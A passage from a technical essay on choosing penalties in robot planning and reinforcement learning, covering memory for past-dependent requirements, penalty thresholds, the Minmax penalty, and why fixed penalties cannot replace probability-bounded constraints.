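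This method makes the model larger. Each set is either on the list or not, so n sets can multiply the number of states by up to 2ⁿ. This is manageable for a handful of requirements, but could be a problem if there is a separate one for every room and every hour.

With several robots, one failure can also incur several different penalties, because one empty battery stops them all. Suppose the first robot's battery runs out at seven o'clock while the second is in room 2. The second robot is stuck there, so it incurs one penalty at eight and another at nine, when people are using the room, and a third for being away from its station at time T. These penalties all result from the first robot's empty battery, but they are added to the same total, so an engineer would be mistaken to read a total of 50,000,000 as five separate violations.

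### Requirements about the past

A guard can refer only to the current values of the model's variables, but many requirements depend on what happened earlier. Suppose a robot that has cleaned the toilets must rinse its brushes at a washing point within three steps. At ten o'clock, the robot is in room 5 with 4 units of charge. It has broken the rule if it cleaned the toilets at six and hasn't rinsed since, but not if it hasn't been to the toilets. The time, position and charge are the same in both cases, so no guard on these variables can penalize one and not the other.

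The model needs an extra variable, m, for the number of steps left before the deadline. It is 0 when no rinse is due, and the robot's moves change it as follows:

| m before the move | Robot goes to the toilets | Robot goes to the washing point | Robot goes anywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | late | 0 | late |
| late | late | late | late |

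The engineer can now put a penalty on the state "late". A second visit to the toilets doesn't restart the countdown, because the first deadline still applies. If each visit restarted the countdown, a robot could postpone rinsing forever by going back to the toilets every two steps.

In the table, "late" is permanent, so the robot incurs the penalty at every remaining step. The engineer can instead penalize each missed deadline once by making "late" last for a single step and then treating the next move as if m were 0.

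If the robot cleans the toilets at the second-to-last step of the schedule, the deadline for the resulting obligation falls in the next cycle. That cycle starts with m = 0, so the obligation disappears. A further penalty for m > 0 at time T closes this loophole.

In PRISM, the variable can go into a small separate module that follows the robot's actions, like the one PRISM's FAQ recommends for recording an action. The FAQ's module has one line that switches its variable from 0 to 1 when the action happens, and another that leaves it at 1 when the action happens again. The second line is needed because an action is available only if every module that mentions it allows it. Without that line, the robot could take the action only once. The module for rinsing therefore needs a line for every action at every value of m.

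If the strategy chooses its actions from current observations alone, as Schnittka and Gleirscher's does, m must also be observable, because otherwise the robot cannot tell that a rinse is due. The extra variable multiplies the number of states by up to five. The simplified building in their parameter tests has 4,879 states, so adding m would give at most 24,395.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a strategy by trial and error, call a device like this a *reward machine*. It is a small finite-state machine that follows events in the environment and issues a reward at each step. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car that must stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection on an ordinary road, but must not stop on a priority road. Four states are enough: on a priority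 road, moving on an ordinary road, stopped on an ordinary road, and rules broken. The car can never leave the last state, and it gets a reward only if it reaches its destination without breaking the rules.

Xu and colleagues call a reward *Markovian* if it depends only on the latest step, and PRISM's reward items are all Markovian. A reward that depends on the car's history isn't Markovian if the state contains only the car's position. *RM-VLM* (2026) explains that it becomes Markovian once the state also includes the reward machine's state. Ordinary methods for finding strategies then work again. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) uses reward machines in this way to build traffic rules into a self-driving car's rewards.

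A deadline counted in whole steps always needs a limited amount of memory. A deadline of n steps takes n + 2 values, or five in the example. Deadlines are harder to track when events can happen at any moment. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) deals with requirements about exact durations, which means storing a list of timing information in the state. This list can grow without limit, which is the main difficulty.

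When a requirement can be written as a temporal-logic query on an MDP, PRISM adds the necessary memory itself and produces a strategy that uses it. With penalties, the engineer has to design the memory by hand. A mistake in that design produces no error message, and the resulting strategy is optimal for a slightly different requirement from the one intended.

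## How large a penalty must be so that savings cannot offset it

Schnittka and Gleirscher write that they chose a penalty of 10,000,000 so that a strategy cannot make up for an invalid state by using less energy. They don't show how they arrived at the number. It is large enough for their model but could be far too small for one where failures happen by chance.

Consider a single requirement with a penalty K that applies once per run, at the first violation. C(σ) is the expected operating cost of a strategy σ, such as its energy or time, and V(σ) is its violation probability, as before. The planner minimises

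J(σ) = C(σ) + K · V(σ)

K has the same unit as the operating cost C(σ). If that unit is minutes, K is the number of minutes the engineer would give up to avoid one certain violation. The *penalty threshold* is the value K must exceed so that no saving in operating cost can make a more dangerous strategy optimal.

### When each strategy is certain to be safe or unsafe

A cleaning timetable either always empties a battery or never does. V(σ) is then 1 or 0, and an unsafe timetable always incurs the full penalty. The cheapest safe timetable wins if

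K > C(cheapest safe) − C(cheapest unsafe)

Costs are never negative, so an unsafe timetable can't save more than the total cost of a safe one. The engineer can easily work out an upper limit for that total without finding either timetable.

The main experiment has five rooms and 24 steps. With the four-unit battery and the repaired clock from the last section, the energy item adds at most 4 per step, or 96 in total. The dirt items add at most 5 × 10,000 per step, or 1,200,000 in total. A timetable that meets all the other requirements therefore has a total of at most 1,200,096, while one that breaks any of them has a total of at least 10,000,000. Schnittka and Gleirscher's penalty is therefore large enough, by a factor of about eight.

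The margin depends on the size of the building. With 50 rooms, the dirt items could total 12,000,000, and this calculation would no longer prove that the penalty is large enough. An engineer who adds rooms or lengthens the schedule should redo the sum.

### When violations are a matter of chance

When a violation is possible but not certain, a penalty larger than the largest saving can still be too small. The library robot's short route saves 3.5 minutes on average but carries a one-in-ten risk of a skid. A penalty of 20 minutes per skid adds only 2 minutes on average, so the short route still has the lower expected total, 4.5 minutes compared with 6. For the longer route to have the lower total, the penalty must exceed 3.5 / 0.1 = 35 minutes.

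To get the general rule, find the strategies with the lowest achievable violation probability and let σ* be the cheapest of them. It beats a riskier strategy σ if

C(σ*) + K · V(σ*) < C(σ) + K · V(σ)

which rearranges to

K > [C(σ*) − C(σ)] / [V(σ) − V(σ*)]

The numerator is what the riskier strategy saves, and the denominator is the extra risk. The penalty threshold is the largest value of this fraction over all strategies riskier than σ*. If the penalty is above the threshold, σ* has a lower total than all of them. If it is below, at least one riskier strategy has a lower total than σ*, and therefore than every strategy as safe as σ*. If no riskier strategy saves anything relative to σ*, any penalty above zero is enough.

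A schedule of fixed length has finitely many deterministic strategies, so the threshold is finite. Choosing between strategies at random doesn't change the threshold, because the total for a random mixture is a weighted average of the individual totals.

Suppose strategy A costs 60 and has a violation probability of 0.02, while strategy B costs 80 and has a violation probability of 0.01. The threshold is (80 − 60) / (0.02 − 0.01) = 2,000:

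| Penalty K | Total for A | Total for B | Optimal strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 + 20 = 80 | 80 + 10 = 90 | A |
| 2,000 | 60 + 40 = 100 | 80 + 20 = 100 | tie |
| 10,000 | 60 + 200 = 260 | 80 + 100 = 180 | B |

B prevents one violation per hundred runs and adds 20 to the cost of each run, so preventing one violation adds 2,000 to the total cost. The penalty must therefore be 2,000 to offset a saving of 20 per run.

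B must be compared with every alternative, not only its closest competitor. For example, a strategy D that costs 10 and has a violation probability of 0.03 saves 70 compared with B for an extra risk of 0.02, which raises the threshold to 3,500. With a penalty of 3,000, B's total cost of 110 is lower than A's 120, but D's is lower still, at 100.

The threshold can also be very large when two strategies are almost equally safe. If A's violation probability were 0.010001 instead of 0.02, it would be one in a million above B's, and the threshold would be 20,000,000. Schnittka and Gleirscher's penalty would select A. That might well be the right choice, since few engineers would accept an extra cost of 20 on every run to prevent one violation in a million runs. Below the threshold, K sets how much extra cost is acceptable for a given reduction in risk, while above it even the smallest reduction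 justifies any cost that could arise in the model.

The same reasoning works for penalties that apply at every unsafe step, with the expected number of unsafe steps in place of V(σ). Suppose a room's flag comes on with probability 0.05 per step, and a robot visits the room every 12 steps. Making one visit a step early, so that the gaps are 11 and 13 steps, raises the expected number of steps with the flag on by about 0.028. At 10,000 per step, this adds 284 to the expected penalty. The energy cost of the whole schedule is at most 96, so no energy saving could offset this increase. At 1,000 per step, the change would add only 28, which an energy saving could offset.

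### The lowest achievable risk may still be high

A penalty above the threshold gives the lowest achievable risk, which isn't necessarily zero. If A and B are the only strategies, B is optimal for every penalty above 2,000, and its violation probability is still 1%. Raising the penalty to a billion changes the total the tool reports but not what the robot does. If the robot runs this schedule every day for a year and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one violation is about 97%.

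To reduce the risk further, the engineer has to give the planner better options, such as a bigger battery, a second robot or a safer route. The penalty only determines how the planner chooses among the strategies the model already allows.

### The Minmax penalty

Real models have far too many strategies to compare one by one, but an engineer can choose a penalty using two bounds instead. If no strategy can save more than S, and the risks of any two strategies are either equal or at least δ apart, a penalty above S/δ is always large enough.

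In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) derived a formula of this kind for reinforcement learning. Their models are MDPs in which each run ends in one of several final states, some of them unsafe. They call a strategy safe if it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, so "safe" again means the lowest achievable risk. They sought a penalty that makes the optimal strategy safe whatever the task rewards, and they call it the *Minmax penalty*. They maximise rewards instead of minimising costs, so their penalties are negative.

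The formula uses two properties of the model. The *diameter* is the highest expected number of steps to a final state, over all starting states and all strategies that are certain to reach one. The *controllability* measures how much the choice of strategy matters. For each pair of strategies, Nangue Tasse and colleagues look for the state from which the two probabilities of ending safely differ most. The controllability is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. If each step's reward is between R_min and R_max, then

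Minmax penalty = (R_min − R_max) × diameter / controllability

or R_min, if that is lower. The diameter limits how much one strategy can gain over another, and the controllability is the smallest difference in risk, so this is S/δ with a minus sign.

Their example is a chain of four states. From the start, one action leads straight to an unsafe state and the other leads through an intermediate state to the goal. Every step has a reward of −1. If entering the unsafe state counts as an ordinary step, the unsafe route has a total of −1 and the safe one −2, so the optimal strategy is unsafe. The reward for entering the unsafe state has to be below −2 to change this. The formula also gives −2, because the rewards range from −1 to 0, the diameter is 2 and the controllability is 1.

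The threshold of −2 includes the ordinary cost of the step. J(σ) adds the penalty to the operating cost, so K only has to exceed 1, the cost of the one step that the unsafe route saves.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also made the chain random, with a parameter p. The controllability is 1 − 2p, so it falls from 1 to 0 as p rises from 0 to 0.5. At p = 0.4 it is 0.2, and dividing by 0.2 makes the penalty five times as large. At p = 0.5 the agent's choices no longer affect its safety, so no penalty can make it safer.

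Taken literally, the definition of controllability gives zero whenever two different strategies are equally safe from every state, and the formula then divides by zero. Two cleaning timetables that never empty a battery would cause this. It happens even in the four-state chain, because both actions have the same effect in the intermediate state. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid the problem there by counting only the "relevant" strategies. The formula should be restricted in the same way everywhere, so that it compares only strategies with different risks.

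### Large enough, but not the smallest

According to part (i) of the main theorem, every optimal strategy is safe if the reward for entering unsafe states is below the Minmax penalty. This agrees with the derivation above, provided that the controllability leaves out equally safe strategies. According to part (ii), the optimal strategy is always unsafe if the reward is above the Minmax penalty, which would make the formula an exact threshold.

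Part (ii) fails when the route with the highest total reward is also the safest. If we swap two labels in the chain, the goal is one step away and the unsafe state is two steps away. The diameter is still 2 and the controllability is still 1, so the Minmax penalty is still −2. Suppose entering the unsafe state has a reward of −1, like any other step. This is above −2, so by part (ii) the optimal strategy should be unsafe. But the route to the goal has a total reward of −1 and the route to the unsafe state has −2, so the optimal strategy goes to the goal without any extra penalty.

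The swapped chain is still a counterexample if part (ii) only means that *some* choice of task rewards would make the optimal strategy unsafe. If ordinary steps can have any reward from −1 to 0, the route to the goal totals at least −1. With a reward of −1.5 for entering the unsafe state, the other route totals at most −1.5. The safe route is therefore always optimal, although −1.5 is above −2.

The formula combines the longest journey in the model with the smallest difference in risk, and these may be unrelated to the strategies that could be optimal. A penalty that satisfies the formula is therefore large enough, but a smaller one may also be enough.

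In a later version of *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes optimal strategies safe regardless of the task rewards. They no longer treat the formula as exact, and use the diameter and controllability only to bound the penalty from above and below. They also prove that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does this efficiently for every model.

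### Learning the penalty by trial and error

A learning agent usually doesn't know the diameter or the controllability, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues replaced them with a much simpler estimate. While it learns, the agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state, where a state's value is the total reward it expects from there on. Whenever it enters an unsafe state, its reward is the lowest value minus the highest, or the lowest reward seen so far if that is lower.

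This estimates the largest possible saving but doesn't divide it by the difference in risk. In the example of A and B, that division turns a saving of 20 into a threshold of 2,000. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect the penalty to grow to the required size as the agent learns, because each accident lowers the agent's value estimates and so increases the next penalty. This requires the agent to have accidents, which is acceptable in a simulation but not with a real robot among people.

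The first test of the method used a small grid with a goal, a patch of lava and a wall. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step. At each step, a random move replaced the agent's chosen move with probability 0.25, called the *slip probability*. The agent trained for 10,000 episodes with either the learned penalty or a fixed one from −5 to 0, and the results were averaged over 70 runs. Small penalties produced strategies that often ended in the lava. Large ones produced safer strategies, but the agent took longer to learn them. The learned penalty was a good compromise.

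They also varied the slip probability from 0 to 0.5. As the moves became more random, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes. It still fell into the lava more often, because it started right next to the lava and the larger penalty couldn't remove that risk.

The harder tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. A robot had to drive to a goal among obstacles using continuous controls and distance sensors. The researchers made the standard task stricter by ending the episode at any collision, with a reward of −1. They compared four methods over ten runs each:

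- TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, with the reward of −1 for collisions
- TRPO with the learned Minmax penalty
- TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which treat collisions as a separate cost with a limit, here set to zero

The first method and the two with a separate cost collected high rewards but kept crashing fairly often, because they had learned short, risky routes. TRPO with the Minmax penalty crashed far less often and collected less reward. The two versions of TRPO differ only in the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 1 was evidently too small for this task. In another test, with a single large pillar between the robot and its goal, the slip probability had little effect on how often the robot failed.

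In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (2026), Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues present the method again, now simply as the difference between the highest and lowest estimated state values. Its main attraction is that it works with any base learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

Large penalties can slow learning or keep it from converging. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) compares controllers trained with different weights on the penalty for violating a constraint. The return was highest with a weight of 0.1, compared with 0, 0.01 and 1, and standard training didn't converge with weights above 1. A penalty can therefore be too large for the learning algorithm while still being too small to guarantee safety. PRISM avoids this problem because it doesn't learn by trial and error, although very large penalties can cause numerical errors.

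The 2023 theory covers only unsafe states that end the run. An empty battery nearly fits, because the cleaning robots can't move afterwards, but an occupied classroom doesn't, because a robot can drive through it and continue its schedule. The threshold for J(σ) doesn't have this limitation and requires only that the penalty apply once, which the engineer can arrange by recording the first violation in the model.

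### When failure lies far in the future

Many learning methods *discount* future rewards and penalties, multiplying one t steps away by γᵗ for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, a penalty 20 steps away counts for about 12% of its size, so it has to be about eight times as large to have the same effect as an immediate one. The queries for the cleaning robots don't discount, so an empty battery counts the same at step 24 as at step 1.

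*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) examines this threshold for systems without randomness. It defines the *viability kernel* as the set of states from which a controller can avoid failure forever. Outside the kernel, failure is inevitable. If there is a limit on how long that failure can take, the paper proves that a finite threshold exists. With any penalty above it, every optimal controller avoids failure when started inside the kernel, and is also the best of all the safe controllers. In theory, raising the penalty further does no harm, for the same reason that B stays optimal for every penalty above 2,000.

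The threshold grows exponentially with the time to failure. In one of their examples, a robot drives along a shelf. It loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but gains 1 per unit of time while falling off the near end, and the penalty applies only when it hits the ground. For a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and a discount that shrinks rewards by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time, their formula gives these thresholds:

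| Duration of the fall | Penalty threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 295 |
| 10 | about 43,900 |

This is why Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earliest unsafe state in a chain of events. In the example, that would mean penalising the robot for leaving the shelf instead of for hitting the ground.

The threshold also depends on how the engineer rewards the task. In another example, a simplified satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If it receives a reward only for reaching a stable orbit, any penalty above zero is enough, because the satellite gains nothing by failing. If it receives 1 per step for being near the right height at any speed, it can collect rewards while speeding past, and the penalty must be at least 111. If it instead loses 1 per step for moving fast, and also loses reward for using its thruster, the penalty must be at least 136, even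 though this design takes reward away for safe manoeuvres rather than adding it for unsafe ones. No reward in any of the three designs is larger than 1.

These results depend on failure being avoidable. If random disturbances can always cause a failure, Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to make the controller worse at its task, and they suggest setting a limit on the risk instead.

More recently, *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) used a similar calculation for learning from recorded data, without new trials. It determines how far the estimated value of an unsafe action must fall for the action to rank below every safe one. The required reduction depends on the highest and lowest rewards and on the number of steps before the action leads to an unsafe state.

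Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, derive a penalty for a self-driving system called SAGE. They assume that once a car is on course for a violation, the violation happens within H steps. In the worst case, the unsafe car earns the highest reward r_max until then, while a safe car earns the lowest reward r_min forever. The penalty must outweigh the difference:

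K > (r_max − r_min) / (γᴴ(1 − γ)) − r_max / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, H = 10 and rewards from 0 to 1, the threshold is about 11. If the lowest reward is −1 instead of 0, the threshold rises to about 121, because a car that drives safely might receive −1 at every step.

Hu and colleagues add a term for SAGE's "fear" signal, a running estimate of danger that also lowers the car's score. They count this term once in the derivation although it applies at every step, so their penalty may be too small if the signal has a large weight. The derivation also compares a manoeuvre that is certain to cause a violation with one that is certain to avoid it. Deterring a manoeuvre that adds only a 1% chance of a crash would require a penalty a hundred times the saving.

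In tests based on recorded Waymo traffic, modified to make other vehicles more dangerous, SAGE crashed in 13.2% of the unseen scenarios and a standard learning algorithm in 43.8%. The task reward in these tests includes a fixed −1 for a crash, which one unit of forward progress is enough to offset. SAGE replaces this with its derived penalty when it learns from a violation. If the standard algorithm used only the task reward, some of the difference in crash rates may come from the penalty rather than SAGE's other features. SAGE may still crash with a sufficient penalty, because the penalty's guarantee applies only to the optimal strategy, which a learning algorithm may not find.

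### Collision penalties in self-driving research

Most researchers who train self-driving systems don't calculate the penalty. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that the simplest and most common approach is a fixed, manually chosen penalty for a collision. They point out that it is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of the other rewards. Most of the reward functions they reviewed add up the terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules without giving safety priority.

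Abouelazm and colleagues repeat an example from Knox and colleagues in which the penalty for a collision is too small. A stationary obstacle blocks the road, and the car incurs a small penalty for every moment it makes no progress. A human driver would wait, but the car may crash, because the penalties for waiting eventually add up to more than the penalty for a collision. If the penalty is 1 for each second of waiting and 50 for a collision, crashing gives a lower total penalty once the wait would last more than 50 seconds.

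Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) make a claim much like Schnittka and Gleirscher's. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, they say they penalise collisions heavily so that avoiding them "dominates all other driving objectives". They chose the penalty of 50 by "empirical fine-tuning".

Their other numbers make it possible to check the claim. In the fast mode, the car receives a speed reward of up to 3 per second, in proportion to the speed limit, so it loses 1.5 by driving at half the limit for one second. If we count only the speed and collision terms, slowing down for that second is worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of a collision by more than 1.5 / 50, or 3 percentage points. The car might also lose its future rewards if a crash ends the run. With their discount factor of 0.99, future speed rewards are worth at most 300, which lowers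 the figure to about 0.4 percentage points. A further penalty applies when the car is less than two seconds from a collision, but it remains small until the last moment. Collision avoidance therefore doesn't dominate speed as the threshold requires.

Braoui and colleagues report no collisions in 25 test runs of the fast mode. This is encouraging, but a car that had an 11% chance of crashing on each run would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 25 runs without a collision.

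A designer could instead derive the penalty from the risk. If slowing to half speed for one second should be worthwhile whenever it lowers the probability of a collision by at least one in a million, the penalty has to be at least 1.5 / 0.000001 = 1,500,000. A learning algorithm would probably struggle with a penalty that large, which may be one reason researchers settle for numbers like 50.

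## Hard, soft and probability-bounded requirements

However large a finite penalty is, the planner may still break the requirement if that gives the lowest expected total. An engineer may want something stricter, or may want to set a limit on the risk instead of a price. The difference shows up when no strategy is perfectly safe. Suppose a robot has three deterministic strategies for the same job:

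| Strategy | Operating cost C(σ) | Violation probability V(σ) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 0.20 |
| Y | 60 | 0.12 |
| Z | 80 | 0.01 |

The right answer depends on the kind of requirement:

- With a *hard* requirement, only strategies with V(σ) = 0 qualify. All three can fail, so the planner returns no strategy.
- With a *soft* requirement, every strategy qualifies, and the planner returns the one with the lowest C(σ) + K · V(σ). If K is 100, this is X, with a total of 50.
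- With a *probability-bounded* requirement, strategies with V(σ) ≤ δ qualify, and the planner returns the cheapest of them. If δ is 0.15, this is Y. If δ is 0.005, the planner returns no strategy.

A hard requirement is therefore a bound with δ = 0. Researchers call a model with probability bounds of this kind a chance-constrained MDP. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives a general definition, in which a safety cost accumulates along each run and must stay within a budget with probability at least 1 − δ. If each violation costs 1 and the budget is zero, this condition becomes V(σ) ≤ δ. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives examples of such limits for spacecraft landings, power cuts and bankruptcy.

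### Infinite penalties

An infinite penalty works like PRISM's rule that a path has infinite cost if it never reaches its target. The planner returns the minimum-cost strategy among those with no risk, as it would for a hard requirement.

If every strategy carries some risk, they all have the same infinite expected cost, as the two risky routes did earlier. An ascent of Mount Everest is such a case, since every route might kill the climbers. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) proposes first finding the strategies with the highest probability of success, then choosing the one with the lowest expected cost over the runs that succeed. Among X, Y and Z, this selects Z.

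A finite penalty above the threshold from the last section, here about 263, also gives Z. If we add a strategy W that costs 100 and has no risk, the threshold rises to 2,000, because W costs 20 more than Z and removes a risk of 0.01. Any penalty above 2,000 gives W, as would a hard requirement. A sufficiently large finite penalty therefore gives the same strategy as a hard requirement when perfect compliance is possible, and the least risky strategy when it isn't.

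Kolobov and colleagues state in a theorem that, above some finite penalty, the optimal strategies are the same as under their two criteria. This needs a small correction, because the two methods agree on the probability of success but can break ties differently. Among strategies that are equally likely to succeed, a finite penalty selects for the lowest average cost over all runs, while their second criterion excludes the cost of failed runs.

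They knew of no principled way to choose the penalty, but found it easy to guess. A penalty of 500 was large enough for all 21 of their test problems, and solving the problems with it was at least ten times as fast as applying the two criteria directly.

### Why no penalty replaces a bound

With a limit of 0.15, the right choice is Y. No value of K produces it:

| Penalty K | Total for X | Total for Y | Total for Z | Optimal strategy |
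|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 72 | 81 | X |
| 200 | 70 | 84 | 82 | X |
| 263 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 82.6 | X and Z nearly tie |
| 400 | 110 | 108 | 84 | Z |

No value of the penalty K makes Y optimal, because Y beats X only if K is above 375 and beats Z only if K is below about 182. As K grows, the optimum switches directly from X to Z at about 263, and the risk falls from 20% to 1%. An engineer who wants a risk of at most 15% therefore gets either X, which exceeds the limit, or Z, which costs 20 more than necessary.

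On a graph with risk on the horizontal axis and cost on the vertical, strategy X is at the lower right and Z is at the upper left. The straight line between them passes through a cost of about 51 at a risk of 0.12, so Y, which has a cost of 60 at that risk, lies above the line.

Strategies with the same total C + K · V also lie on a straight line, which slopes down more steeply as K grows. The optimum is the first point that a line with this slope touches as it slides up from the bottom left. The line touches X first if it is shallow and Z first if it is steep. It never touches Y first, because Y lies above the segment joining X and Z.

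The *convex hull* of a set of points is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around them. A penalty can select only strategies on the lower-left edge of this shape. Y isn't on that edge, even though it is *Pareto optimal* among the three strategies, meaning that no other is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Schnittka and Gleirscher warn that their search may have missed some optimal cleaning strategies, partly because of non-convexity. It would miss a timetable in Y's position however finely they varied the penalties.

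The gap can also appear when the choices are continuous. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give an example in *Position*, where they argue for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning. The aim is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x, while keeping sin x no greater than a limit ε between 0 and 1. The best choice is the x at which sin x equals ε. But minimising cos x + c · sin x gives π/2 for every c below 1 and 0 for every c above 1. As c passes 1, the optimum jumps from violating the limit to keeping sin x further below it than necessary, like the jump from X to Z.

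This example only works with a limit above zero. If ε were 0, the right choice would be x = 0, and any c above 1 would lead to it. Penalties can therefore prevent violations entirely where that is possible, but in general they can't enforce a limit such as "at most 15%".

*Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different kind of penalty, which applies only when the share of simulated runs that break a constraint exceeds the allowed share. If the robot's penalty were K times the risk above 0.15, it would be 0 for Y and Z and 0.05K for X, so any K above 600 would select Y. PRISM's reward items can't express this penalty because they attach to states and actions, whereas the excess depends on the risk of the whole strategy.

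### Choosing between strategies at random

So far the planner has had to commit to one strategy. Suppose it can also choose at random before each run, picking X with probability 14/19 (about 74%) and Z otherwise. The overall risk is then exactly 0.15 and the expected cost is about 43, much less than the 60 for Y.

On the graph, mixtures of X and Z fill the line between them, and mixtures of all three fill the triangle. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves the general version for long-run average costs, in which the achievable combinations form a convex shape with flat sides and every Pareto-optimal combination is a mixture of the shape's corners.

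Randomising makes Y unnecessary, but a penalty still can't replace the bound. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), if the achievable set is convex, every Pareto-optimal strategy is optimal for *some* set of weights. The 74% mixture is optimal when K is 50/0.19, or about 263.16, but so are X, Z and every other mixture of the two, with risks from 1% to 20%. The penalty therefore doesn't single out the mixture that meets the limit, and a tool that returns deterministic strategies will return X or Z. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) calls the belief that a fixed weight solves the constrained problem the "scalarization fallacy".

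A drawback of the mixture is that its 15% risk is an average over coin tosses. On a day when the coin selects X, everyone involved can know that the risk is 20%.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a related problem with limits on expected cost, which occurs even with deterministic strategies. In its example, a rover must drive through one of two cave tunnels. Tunnel A has a higher reward but a 50% chance of rocks, which would do 10 units of damage to the wheels. Tunnel B has no rocks. The expected damage must not exceed 5. The rover has a sensor that is right 80% of the time. If it detects rocks, the expected damage in tunnel A rises to 8, and if it doesn't, the expected damage falls to 2. The average is still 5, so under the optimal strategy the rover drives into tunnel A even after the sensor has detected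 rocks. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

They solve this by applying the limit again after every observation. This prevents the rover from driving into probable rocks, but it can make information harmful. Suppose the library robot may skid on at most 10% of days. Its short route still takes 2 minutes, plus 5 after a skid, but its long route now takes 12. Without a floor sensor, it can take the short route every day, averaging 2.5 minutes. With a perfect sensor and a limit that applies after each reading, it must take the long route on wet days, and the average rises to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 minutes. The sensor prevents every skid, but further safety has no value once the limit is met. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, first gave an example in which a chance constraint makes the value of perfect information negative.

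Fixed penalties avoid both problems. The penalty for wheel damage is the same before and after the sensor reading, so a rover that replans halfway has no reason to change its original plan. And a robot that minimises an expected total can always ignore a sensor, so having one can't raise that expected total.

### Should safety have a price?

Many researchers object to penalties for a more basic reason than the missing strategy Y. They think that safety shouldn't be exchangeable for energy or time at all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that safety is "not merely another reward term", partly because violations can be rare but catastrophic. The full argument goes roughly like this:

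1. Some harms are so serious that no saving in energy or time could justify them.
2. A finite penalty sets a rate at which the planner exchanges harm for savings.
3. For any finite penalty, then, a large enough saving or a small enough risk would make the planner accept the harm.
4. A planner should never be able to make that exchange.
5. Safety therefore belongs in a constraint.

Premises 2 and 3 are correct. With Schnittka and Gleirscher's penalty of 10,000,000, the planner will accept a one-in-a-million risk for any saving above 10. But premise 3 is about all possible models. In a given model with a penalty above the threshold, no strategy saves enough to outweigh the penalty for its added risk.

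Premise 1 is the weak point because it is about harms, while a planner chooses between *probabilities* of harm. People who would never accept certain death for money still climb mountains. A constraint that allows any risk also implies a trade-off between savings and violations. With a limit of 0.15, the planner picks Y over Z, saving 20 but adding 0.11 to the risk, so it implicitly accepts one violation for each 182 or so saved.

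I think accountability is the better argument for constraints, and Ramirez and colleagues make it well. A stated limit is either met or not, so other people can check it and object to it, and anyone who relaxes it has visibly changed the requirement. Lowering a penalty looks like routine tuning. In the example, changing K from 400 to 200 raises the risk from 1% to 20%, but a reader couldn't tell that from the value of K alone.

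The jump also makes penalties hard to set. Undurti and How (2010), in *An Online Algorithm for Constrained POMDPs*, found that they don't lead to good solutions in robot planning. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* attributes this to their sensitivity to the exact value, which makes strategies take too much or too little risk. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. The 14 smallest weights gave averages of at most 54%, and the six largest gave at least 75%. They concede that a finer search might have hit the target.

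The main argument for soft requirements is that a planner with no admissible strategy gives the robots no guidance. Suppose a charger breaks overnight and no timetable can now meet every requirement. If the requirements are hard, the planner returns nothing, and the robots fall back on default behaviour that may not have been optimised for safety. Guo and Zavlanos (2017) address this case in *Probabilistic Motion Planning under Temporal Tasks and Soft Constraints*. They normally minimise cost subject to a limit on the risk of failing the task. When the task is certain to fail, they treat it as soft and look for a strategy that enters bad states as rarely as possible.

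If a query with hard requirements returns an empty result, the engineer learns that the requirements conflict. With soft requirements, the query still returns a timetable, and the engineer has to check its total penalty to notice the conflict. An engineer can combine the two approaches by running the query with hard requirements first and using penalties only if it fails.

For learning systems, Nangue Tasse and colleagues also argue that designing a separate safety cost can be as difficult as designing a reward, so it is simpler to improve the reward. They rely on Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis", that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single signal. X, Y and Z are a counterexample if the goal is a risk of "at most 15%", but Nangue Tasse and colleagues aim for the lowest achievable risk, which a large enough penalty does capture. Calling a requirement a constraint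 also doesn't ensure that a learning algorithm will satisfy it. In the *SB-TRPO* (2025) tests, no method, including those designed for constraints, came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks.

### Three cases

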